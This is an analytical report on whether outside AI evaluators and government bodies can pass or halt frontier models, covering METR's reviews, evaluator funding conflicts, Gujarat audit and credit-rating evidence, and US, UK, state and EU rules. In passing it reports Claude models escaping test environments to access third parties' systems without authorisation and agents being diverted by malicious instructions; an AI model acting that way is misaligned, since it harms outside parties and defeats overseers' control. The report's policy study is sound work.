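| *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | Withhold its own non-public details, or leave silently | Companies removed some details; METR flagged only those it thought highly relevant |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Veto the review or redact any of it | Made no redactions; suggested minor changes |
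| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Redacted most of the key evidence |

Anthropic's explanation was that the confidential information could help other developers go faster. This is a serious reason, because if Anthropic has found ways to double its pace, publishing them could speed up the whole industry. But a company could use the same reason to justify removing almost any good evidence of acceleration, and more of it when the finding is more alarming.

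Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and now its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. So in this case the company did not use the missing evidence to dispute the verdict. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation, but backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company, because he wanted legislators to see the full report.

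It's also debatable how adverse the main finding was to Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. Some investors would be pleased to hear that its models were improving twice as fast. METR's criticism of the August risk report is better evidence that it can publish conclusions a company would dislike.

### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic revised its position over two weeks in successive versions of its share prospectus. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated progress. On 10 November, five days after METR's publications, it said it had determined that it had met the threshold.

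Anthropic's stated grounds, which Zinner quotes, were "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Anthropic added that it was not relying on what it had observed from current models. Its policy allows this, since the threshold applies if the company will "observe or expect" a doubling. The rule makes sense because by the time benchmark scores confirm that research has sped up, the faster research has already happened.

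In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. This is compatible with the prospectus, despite the apparent contradiction, because the system card was about one model and the prospectus was about where the company expected its research to go.

The public evidence does not establish that METR forced Anthropic to act. Anthropic had warned that it might soon meet the threshold before METR published anything. METR may have influenced the company before publication, since Anthropic had to read METR's findings to decide what to redact. But Anthropic cited its own expectations, whereas METR had mainly measured progress that had already occurred. Cotra thought, based on METR's report and Anthropic's policy, that the company had already crossed the threshold and that no forecasts were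 needed to show this.

Anthropic's determination is even harder for outsiders to check than METR's estimate. The company has not disclosed which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. The evidence that METR had seen but could not share included forecasts of future models' results.

The determination did not commit Anthropic to stopping anything. At this threshold, the company plans to record critical AI development work and use AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by people and models. It also plans ambitious security research, more systematic tests of alignment, and better internal searches for jailbreaks. In the prospectus, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

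### Did METR judge whether to release a model?

None of these verdicts is advice to release, withhold or withdraw a model. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol came closest, because METR judged an unreleased model against OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, but it was judging the model's capability, not whether OpenAI should release it.

In October 2025, METR recommended that Anthropic keep better records of incidents, test its monitors against models with known faults, and consider removing discussions of scheming from its training data. It made no recommendation about whether Opus 4 should stay on sale, and did not explain why. The closest it comes to an explanation is its stated purpose of informing the public, which leaves the decision to somebody else.

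Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives another reason, again as a personal view. Cotra thinks outsiders could one day usefully verify and audit companies' safety claims, but that the science is not yet ready for it. Companies rarely make standardised claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to seize control.

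This is a limit of the evidence, and it explains a reluctance to write "safe enough" better than a reluctance to write "halt", because some people will see a reason to stop if nobody can confidently set an upper limit on a risk. METR's wording is also too vague to show them whether the risk is acceptable. Its 2025 review called the risk from Opus 4 "low" in one place and "very low" in another, and gave no number for either. A one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe and a one-in-a-million chance could both be called "very low", but a regulator might accept only the second.

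In its reviews of Anthropic's 2025 and February 2026 reports, METR criticised the reasoning but accepted the conclusion. It may have done so because the models weren't dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, as its tests and months of public use suggested. Or METR may be gentler because it needs companies' cooperation, an explanation that gets some support from its admission about unflattering claims. The May review is evidence against this second explanation, since METR came close to rejecting Anthropic's conclusion and said so publicly. But no case has yet shown what METR would publish if it thought a company was badly wrong about the risk itself.

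Suppose Larch's maker argued that the model posed very little risk, but a reviewer had the recording of an untrained volunteer making a virus with Larch's help. On METR's 2025 scale, the reviewer could grade the argument "critical" and reject the conclusion. Nothing METR has described would stop the reviewer from adding that the company should withdraw Larch. Whether the public heard about it would depend on the terms of the review. The October 2026 terms would let the company veto publication. The *Frontier Risk Report* terms would let it quietly leave before approving the use of its information. If the company could only redact non-public information, as under the November terms, it could remove the recording, but the reviewer could still tell readers that important evidence was missing.

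Even then, the warning might come too late. METR's November review covered models as they stood on 15 July, 16 weeks earlier. If Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, it had made about 32 weeks of progress at the old rate by the time the review came out.

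## Do payment and the need for access change what evaluators conclude?

A randomised trial of pollution auditors in India showed that auditors can become much more lenient when they rely on the companies they check to hire them. Nobody appears to have measured whether this happens to AI evaluators. Some evaluators avoid the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing fees, but they still need companies' permission to examine unreleased models.

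### Fees, access and wider ties

Suppose an evaluator finds that the AI model Larch gives criminals a worrying amount of help. If the company that makes Larch is paying for the work, the evaluator may soften its report to keep the client. An unpaid evaluator may do the same so that the company will let it test the next model. The evaluator may also be trying to sell the company software, or its staff may hope to work there one day.

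METR has gone furthest to avoid fees. It is funded mainly by donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies, and turns down donations from frontier AI companies' employees. It can afford to, since in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. But METR accepts a lot of free tokens for using the companies' models, and a company that fell out with METR could withdraw these along with METR's access.

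Apollo Research thinks evaluators should charge for their work. It generally asks for a fair market rate but refuses any payment that depends on the outcome, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It also refuses separate grants and investments from organisations it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from that company's evaluation. A company therefore can't pay Apollo for a particular result, but if it dislikes the result, it can hire another evaluator next time.

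In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. It had raised money from investors to build safety products and planned to offer them first to companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents. Several companies now use its monitoring tool, Watcher. A company could therefore be both Apollo's evaluation client and its software customer. As a safeguard, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of Apollo and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations.

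Transluce takes no fee for its OpenAI pilot, but it earns commercial income elsewhere. In a fundraising appeal, it said earned revenue made up about 20% of its funding and that it hoped to turn this into a sustainable business. It also said donations let it put the public interest ahead of conflicting commercial incentives.

Goodfire has an odder conflict of interest. Anthropic invested in its Series A (*Announcing our $50M Series A*), and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Its tie to Anthropic could make it too harsh on OpenAI. But Goodfire also recruited from OpenAI and sells tools for understanding models, so it has reasons to stay on good terms with the company. Its investors will want those sales to grow, since they valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion in February 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform*, 2026).

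Commercial assurance firms depend on fees more directly. Anthropic has set up an evaluation practice with the consulting firm Accenture. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) treats this as an example of developers commissioning and paying for their own evaluations. A consulting firm may also want to sell the same client other services, whose fees could exceed the fee for the evaluation.

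An evaluator can limit this dependence without giving up fees altogether. The AI safety organisation FAR.AI says in *We are committed to transparency* that it caps its revenue from for-profit AI developers at 10% of its total. Brundage and colleagues write that it isn't obvious how much revenue from one client should count as a threat to an AI auditor's independence.

A cap on revenue would not address staff moving between evaluators and AI companies. Two of the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed had earlier worked for outside evaluators. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explained why METR needs donations and wrote that it has to compete directly with AI companies for staff. An evaluator who might want a job at OpenAI next year has a reason not to annoy it. Apollo's rule on financial interests would cover someone who owns shares in a company, but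 probably not someone who hopes to work there. However, people who have worked inside these companies know where to look for problems, and evaluators would lose that knowledge if they were banned from hiring them.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that these incentives matter comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 its High Court began requiring heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution on three visits a year and reported to the plant and the state regulator. On paper, the regulator could disqualify an auditor for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

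Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They took all 473 plants that had to have this type of audit in two industrial regions, randomly assigned 233 to the new system, and left the other 240 in the old one.

In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate third of auditors received 52,500 rupees and the least accurate third 35,000, according to the economists' separate report on the trial, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013).

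Under the old system, 29% of audits wrongly reported a reading as within the legal limit. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by the research centre that worked on the trial, gives worse figures for particulate matter (soot and dust). Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, when 59% did. They placed nearly three-quarters of plants just below the limit, where only 19% belonged, a pattern that honest mistakes would not produce.

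The new system reduced false passes by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more accurately under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. Plants also polluted less, and the dirtiest made the largest cuts. The regulator could shut off a plant's water and electricity, and often did, so plants had good reason to take an accurate report seriously.

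Low fees may explain some of the false passes better than a wish to please the client does. Plants in the old system paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors probably skipped measurements and made up the results. Duflo and colleagues found that many of the auditors with the best reputations had scaled back or closed their audit businesses because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit.

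The researchers introduced all the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed, and someone who copied only the central pool could not count on an 80% drop in false passes. They found some evidence, from outside the randomised comparison, that paying for accuracy helped further. Rotation may not be enough either, since Gujarat's old system already had a three-year limit and its auditors still passed plants that should have failed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that rotation also leaves evaluators less familiar with a developer's systems.

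### Credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds. Its rival S&P charged investors until July 1974, when it also began charging issuers. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds between 1971 and 1978.

When only Moody's charged bond issuers for ratings, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. The average rise was small, about a fifth of a rating category, but it occurred only in bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a good rating, which is consistent with a conflict of interest.

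The higher ratings were not necessarily wrong, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults once issuers were paying them. A paying issuer might tell an agency more about its finances, which could make a rating both higher and more accurate. In Gujarat, by contrast, the researchers had independent pollution measurements, so they knew which reports were false. AI evaluators face a trade-off similar to the rating agencies', since a company that trusts an evaluator may show it more.

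Ownership ties can also bias ratings, even when no fee is involved. In *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015) studied two shareholders that together owned about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P did to bonds from companies in which those shareholders had large investments, and the researchers could not attribute the gap to better information at Moody's. A similar problem could arise if Goodfire assessed Anthropic, which has invested in it.

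### What an adverse report costs

A simple calculation illustrates the pressure on an evaluator. The numbers are invented. Suppose an evaluator expects four more assignments from Larch's maker. After a favourable report, it has a 0.9 chance of keeping each one. After an adverse report, the chance falls to 0.6. The adverse report therefore costs it:

(4 × 0.9) − (4 × 0.6) = 3.6 − 2.4 = 1.2 expected assignments

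Losing 1.2 assignments costs the evaluator $240,000 if each would have brought in $200,000 of profit. An evaluator that charges nothing avoids this financial loss, but it still loses 1.2 chances to examine a model, which is serious for an organisation like METR.

Two other arrangements would remove the whole loss. In the first row below, the company chooses its evaluator. In the second, a lottery gives the evaluator an even chance of each assignment. In the third, the evaluator has a guaranteed right to examine the next four models.

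| Arrangement | Expected assignments after a favourable report | After an adverse report | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company chooses | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Random assignment | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Guaranteed access | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Under the lottery, the evaluator gets less work than it would from a company it had pleased, but it gains nothing by pleasing the company. This works only if the company can't leave the lottery or cancel the guarantee after a bad report.

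Re-checking reports also helps, though it may not be enough alone. Suppose one report in five is re-checked, as in Gujarat, and being exposed as too lenient lowers an evaluator's chance of keeping each assignment from 0.9 to 0.3. Getting caught would lose it 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 assignments. At a one-in-five chance of getting caught, leniency would lose it 0.48 assignments on average, well below the 1.2 it would lose by being honest, so an evaluator that cared only about future work would write the lenient report.

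When evaluators are assigned at random, they don't lose work by reporting honestly, so even a small chance of being caught in a false report and dropped from the lottery gives them a reason to be honest. This might be why the Gujarat package worked so well, but the trial can't confirm it.

### Would AI evaluators behave the same way?

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors, but J-PAL considers it reasonable to assume that adapted versions of the reforms would produce similar results in other audit markets. AI evaluation is only partly comparable to these markets.

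The need for access probably puts more pressure on AI evaluators than it did on auditors in Gujarat, where an auditor who lost one plant could look for another among hundreds. If an AI evaluator's four assignments came from four different companies, it would lose only 0.3 of an assignment by offending one of them, provided the others didn't mind. But there are only a few frontier developers, and they could all read the adverse report. Kalkar and colleagues write that independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of this small group. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* lists companies' willingness to give METR access among the factors that would decide whether it becomes an auditor.

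Reputation should protect evaluators' honesty better in AI than it did in Gujarat's plant audits. Gujarat's regulator thought the audits were useless and reviewed them mostly as a formality, so plants had little reason to pay more for an auditor people believed. An AI company that wants to reassure investors or legislators gains little from an evaluator nobody trusts. Journalists and rival researchers also read evaluation reports closely, and the millions of people who use a model after release may find what the evaluator missed. Reputation works well for claims that outsiders can check, such as how easily users can get round a filter, but much less well for a claim that a catastrophe is very unlikely, because a lenient evaluator might be wrong for years without anyone noticing.

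AI evaluators have also published adverse reports and kept their access. Three months after METR's harsh May 2026 review, Anthropic let METR staff work inside the company, and OpenAI invited METR back after the Hugging Face investigation. A fall from 0.9 to 0.6 therefore looks too pessimistic in METR's case for criticism of this kind.

But METR is unusually prominent, and a company that dropped it would attract attention. Less famous researchers have less protection. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites warnings in earlier work that people who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, so its criticism stopped short of the most damaging conclusion. Nobody knows how a company would treat an evaluator that had publicly told it to withdraw its best-selling model.

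No study appears to have directly measured whether dependence on companies biases AI evaluators' verdicts. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) comes closest, using a computer simulation in which companies get early access to a leaderboard, a public ranking of models. The strength of that advantage was a modelling choice, made so that the effect would stand out from random variation between runs. The company best placed to fill the extra places on the leaderboard benefited, regardless of how careful it was about safety. The simulation shows how unequal access could distort a ranking, but it doesn't measure how often real evaluators soften their reports.

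The same work cites a real example. Meta privately tested 27 versions of a model on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. A company that can test many versions in private and publish the best result will look better than it should, even if the leaderboard's staff are honest. This is evidence of an unfair procedure, and it concerns general performance rather than safety.

Measuring bias in safety verdicts would require something like Gujarat's re-checks. A second evaluator with nothing to lose could test the same version of Larch and compare its results with the first evaluator's. That could work for a capability finding, but it would be much harder for a verdict such as "very low risk", because no instrument can measure the true risk of a catastrophe the way the engineering colleges measured soot. Two unbiased evaluators could reach different verdicts from the same evidence.

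### Evaluators who benefit from finding danger

An evaluator can also have reasons to exaggerate risks. Many donors fund this work because they worry about AI, and they might lose interest if every model turned out to be harmless. Apollo received its start-up grant under a programme called "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", according to Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*. Apollo also sells a tool that watches AI agents for misbehaviour, and alarming research about agents helps sell it. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht lists evaluators' close ties to the wider AI safety movement among the threats to their future role in policy.

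*Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that when investors pay for credit ratings, as many critics of issuer-paid ratings would prefer, the ratings can be biased towards what those investors want. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, whose scrutiny seemed to counteract it. Funding AI safety evaluators through donations instead of company fees could similarly shift the bias from what companies want to what donors want. Scrutiny from well-informed readers who disagree with the donors could help to limit that bias.

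Company pressure and donor pressure won't necessarily cancel out, because they can affect different parts of the work. A company that controls access mostly influences how an evaluator words an awkward finding, while a donor has more influence over what the evaluator studies. An evaluator could spend all its time looking for deception because donors care about it, then describe what it finds too gently because it wants the company to grant it access again.

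Critics have also accused the same organisations of the opposite bias. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an online essay by someone worried about human extinction, argues that evaluations by groups such as Apollo and METR have ended up helping AI companies. Either set of critics could be right, so complaints from both sides don't show that the evaluators are unbiased.

METR's published verdicts fit poorly with the charge that evaluators exaggerate risk. Some of its donors fund work on catastrophic risks, yet it repeatedly agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low. Apollo's decision not to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't fit the charge either, since a frightening report would probably have brought Apollo more attention.

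## Can a government body or a legally required auditor pass or stop a model?

The European Commission can make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company that refuses. British and American government testers have no such power, and neither do the external auditors that six companies have promised the White House they will hire. None of these bodies certifies that a frontier model is safe.

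Government evaluators don't rely on fees from the companies they evaluate. The British and American ones still need those companies' cooperation, because companies give them access to unreleased models voluntarily.

### Early warnings in Britain

The UK government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* states that the institute's mission is to "minimise surprise" to the country and to humanity from rapid advances in AI. The institute can fulfil that mission without affecting any release. If it warns ministers that Larch helps people make viruses, they will not be surprised by what Larch can do, even if its developer then releases it.

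Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* (2024) reported that the institute's results do not formally designate any system "safe" or "unsafe". techUK (2024), a technology trade association, said that the institute is not a regulator and described its tests as early warnings of potential harm.

UK AISI's stated reason for this was that the science was too young for outside evaluations to work as certification, meaning confident assurance that a particular system is safe. That is a good reason to withhold a verdict of "safe", since a clean test shows little about rare catastrophes, but a much weaker reason to withhold "unsafe", since one reproducible success at a dangerous task can be nearly conclusive. If the institute had the recording of an untrained volunteer making a virus with Larch's help, its testers could describe what they had seen and warn ministers,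 but the institute's mandate, rather than immature science, would prevent them from issuing or enforcing a formal verdict of "unsafe".

Better science alone would therefore not make the institute a certifier. The government would also have to change what the institute's results are used for and decide how much risk is acceptable.

UK AISI may warn ministers about a model without telling the public. It has said that it cannot release all its results because they often contain sensitive material, but that they give governments a basis for deciding "if, when and how to intervene". In 2024 the institute would not say which companies' models it had tested, so outsiders could not tell whether a model had alarmed the testers or had never been tested. It has since become more open, and it named Claude Opus 4.6 in its results on that model. But it still cannot make a company wait for it to finish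 testing, so OpenAI was able to release GPT-5.5 before the institute had verified the final safeguards.

### The American testing centre

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a scientific agency that does not regulate companies. The Commerce Department created CAISI in June 2025 by renaming and refocusing the US AI Safety Institute. In its announcement, the department told CAISI to make voluntary agreements with developers, write voluntary guidelines and test models for national security risks, especially hacking and biological and chemical weapons. It also told CAISI to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

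The centre can therefore report what a model can do, but its job does not include passing or stopping the model. Its capability findings can still be harsh. In 2025 it evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and reported that agents built on one of them were, on average, 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task.

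Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so the centre did not need the company's permission to test them. An American company with a closed model can negotiate terms before giving the centre access. The centre also has a reason to welcome results that favour American companies, because part of its job is to promote their interests. The DeepSeek figure may still be right, but this is a reason for other evaluators to repeat the test.

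### Thirty days before release

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asks companies to submit frontier models for government review 30 days before full public release. The request is voluntary (Burg and Worcester, 2026, *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*). Trump had called off a signing event in May because he disliked an earlier version, and told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The 30-day period was shorter than some in the industry had expected (Fortune, 2026).

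Thirty days is still generous for outside testing, since the UK institute and Apollo had much less time with Claude Opus 4.6. In a month, government testers could run hundreds of thousands of automated prompts and give experts time to attack the safeguards, but they probably could not run a long biology laboratory trial like the one Anthropic supported.

The window also has to cover fixes and retesting. Suppose the testers find a way round Larch's filter on day 25 and the company delivers a fix on day 28. The testers then have two days to check it. If they can't finish, the company can launch anyway, and the government is in roughly the same position as the UK institute was with GPT-5.5.

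Larch might never reach the testers. Burg and Worcester report that the government decides which models to cover by assessing their "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that was very good at biology but mediocre at hacking could fall outside the scheme, no matter how much it helped people make pathogens. Astra, which OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, would be a much more obvious candidate.

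Like other checks tied to public release, the review comes too late to prevent harm during testing or in-house use, such as the attack on Hugging Face the month after Trump signed the order.

Outsiders know very little about what the reviewers can conclude. On 9 September, advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the confidential framework behind the order. In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they argued that officials should openly develop the rules for reviewing frontier models. The order also provides for classified benchmarks, according to the summary in *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

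The government has good reason to keep the tests secret, since a detailed hacking benchmark could help attackers and a company that knew the questions could train its model to pass. But it could still publish the rules of the review, such as whether reviewers may advise against a release, who receives that advice and whether the company has to reply. Unless those rules are public, when a company releases a model that the government has reviewed, readers can't tell whether the reviewers were satisfied or objected and were ignored.

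The order was unlikely to become a licensing system under this administration. The White House fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens with the president's record of removing his predecessor's AI policies and opposing onerous regulation.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general.) Elon Musk signed for xAI, though later announcements list his company as SpaceX. *Superintelligence Accord* (Silva, 2026) describes the document as a one-page voluntary pledge. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project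 optimism and police yourselves."

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out the four layers of control that the companies accepted. The accord gave no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the government's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and the White House published them on 3 December. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Trump announced the task force in October, under Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The dates below come from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

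| Commitment in the accord | What the companies agreed in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and problems get fixed | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
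| An independent board committee that oversees the work and receives the reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

The accord covers some areas that the June order does not. Its controls apply during training and are meant to address biological and chemical risks as well as hacking. They are also supposed to stop models from accessing other people's systems in unintended ways. Mascellino connects this last aim to several incidents at the signatories, including four in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed third parties' systems without authorisation.

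But the deadlines come in an awkward order. A company must hire its auditor by the end of December but has until the end of January to set minimum standards for the controls the auditor will assess. Larch's maker could sign a contract in December without either side knowing what counts as a pass. The auditor might help write the standards in January, which could improve them, but it would then be judging its own work. Stan also points out that the companies haven't agreed on a date by which the auditors must finish, so the board committee could hold its January meeting with no audit to read.

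### What could an auditor conclude under the accord?

The external auditor assesses whether a company's controls work. This does not determine whether its model is safe enough, because the company chooses the standard that the controls have to meet.

Suppose Larch's maker requires its filter to block at least 95% of dangerous biology questions. The auditor sends 2,000 of them and the filter blocks 1,930, or 96.5%. The auditor can report that the filter meets the standard, although it let through 70 questions that might help someone make a pathogen. If the company had set the standard at 99%, the filter would have failed. An auditor that may only compare the filter with the company's standard can't report that 95% is too low.

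Now suppose the filter blocks only 1,500 questions. The auditor reports that it doesn't work, and the board committee must make sure the company fixes it. None of the four commitments requires the company to stop selling Larch in the meantime or forbids the auditor from recommending that it stop, so whether the auditor can reach a verdict of "halt" depends on its contract with the company. The auditor's report goes to the board committee, and the commitments don't include publishing it. OpenAI has already presented its embedded assessments as fulfilling its obligations under the accord.

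Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord also does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business from stricter rules on qualifications.

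Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another firm that audits technology companies, has a similar interest. His article *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) calls for rules for auditors under the accord, partly to stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Gujarat's pollution audits support that argument, since low fees there drove many reputable auditors to cut back or leave.

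Desai's proposals that assessors disclose commercial relationships, use defined criteria, explain their methods and undergo independent quality review would help with several problems. She also notes that understanding model behaviour and checking a company's controls take different skills, and that people with one skill aren't automatically qualified to assess everything. The accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" seems to let a company hire whichever it prefers. An accounting firm might establish that Larch's filter was on every day in October without noticing that it was easy to fool.

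But a company could meet all of Desai's conditions and still choose its auditor, pay it and replace it after a bad report. Accreditation shows that an auditor is competent and follows a recognised process, but it does much less to offset the auditor's interest in being rehired. Desai also lets the developer decide whether a serious finding calls for restricting release, so even under her stricter version the auditor could not order a halt.

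The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump told reporters that it was morally binding. A company that ignored it would mostly risk embarrassment. A company that lied about having hired an auditor might face a legal case for deceiving consumers, but one that hired a weak auditor and said so would probably have kept its promise. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

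### The bill that one senator stopped

On the day the companies signed the accord, one US senator blocked a bill that would have made reviews of AI models mandatory. The bill was up for quick passage in the Senate, which any single senator can stop by objecting, so the objection is weak evidence of how many senators would have voted for the bill.

Mandatory reviews would close a large gap in the June order, because a company could no longer decline to take part. But they would not necessarily make "halt" a possible verdict, because a law can force a company to submit its model and still leave it free to ignore the findings. To stop Larch, a reviewer would also need the power to delay its release, or a rule barring the company from launching the model without the reviewer's approval. Under an approval rule, an inconclusive verdict would keep Larch off the market, whereas under the June order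 it has no effect.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators. Each developer must publish a safety framework that describes its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also report how much third-party evaluators were involved, though it could comply by reporting that it barely used them.

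The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the act does not give anyone the power to approve or ban a model. If an outside evaluator advised against releasing Larch, and its maker published an accurate report of that advice but released the model anyway, ignoring the advice would not break the disclosure rules.

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, went much further. It would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and from 2026 it would have required an annual third-party audit. The auditor would have checked whether the developer was complying with the act, so it could have concluded that the developer was not complying. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

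New York's legislature passed a similar ban on unreasonably risky releases in June 2025, as part of the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. The amended act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, mainly requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents promptly. It also creates a state office to oversee these developers. Both states ended up with a duty to disclose instead of a rule that could have supported a verdict of "halt".

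One reason to drop the ban was that "unreasonable risk" is a vague standard, so a developer might not know whether it had broken the law until after a disaster. Outside evaluators would also have had trouble applying the standard, since it sets no numerical bar. But the ban would have given the state something to enforce in a clear case. For example, if Larch's maker had launched it after seeing the recording of the volunteer, the company's lawyers would have struggled to argue that the risk was reasonable.

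Another Californian proposal, SB 813, would have created a formal pass. As introduced in 2025, the bill would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models and developers. Certification would have given a developer a defence against some lawsuits over harm its model caused. The bill stalled in the state senate.

Under this design, the company would have benefited from a favourable verdict and been harmed by losing a certificate. But the design might also have had the same problem as credit ratings. If several organisations could issue certificates, Larch's maker could have gone to the most lenient one, and the certifiers would have known this. The state could have withdrawn a lax certifier's designation, but only after noticing that it was lax, which could have taken years if the certificate concerned a rare catastrophe.

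State rules also face opposition from the White House. Its fact sheet on the June order mentions a December 2025 order against what it calls an inconsistent and costly set of state requirements. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law, but it can make legislators more reluctant to pass a stricter one.

### Europe's power to recall a model

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models, which it exercises through its AI Office. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, although a company can argue otherwise.

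Suppose Larch is such a model and is already on sale in Europe when the recording of the volunteer comes to light. A panel of independent scientists advises the Commission and can send it a formal alert. The Commission can demand documents from Larch's maker. It can then evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission may then request that the company reduce the risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

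The Commission can fine a company that does not comply with such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing access to the model, so Larch's maker would risk a fine if it kept the evaluators out to prevent an adverse finding. The company could challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

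The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, a year after the companies' duties began. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into line. In December 2026 the Commission had held the powers for only four months, which is too short a time to judge how readily it would use them against a popular American model.

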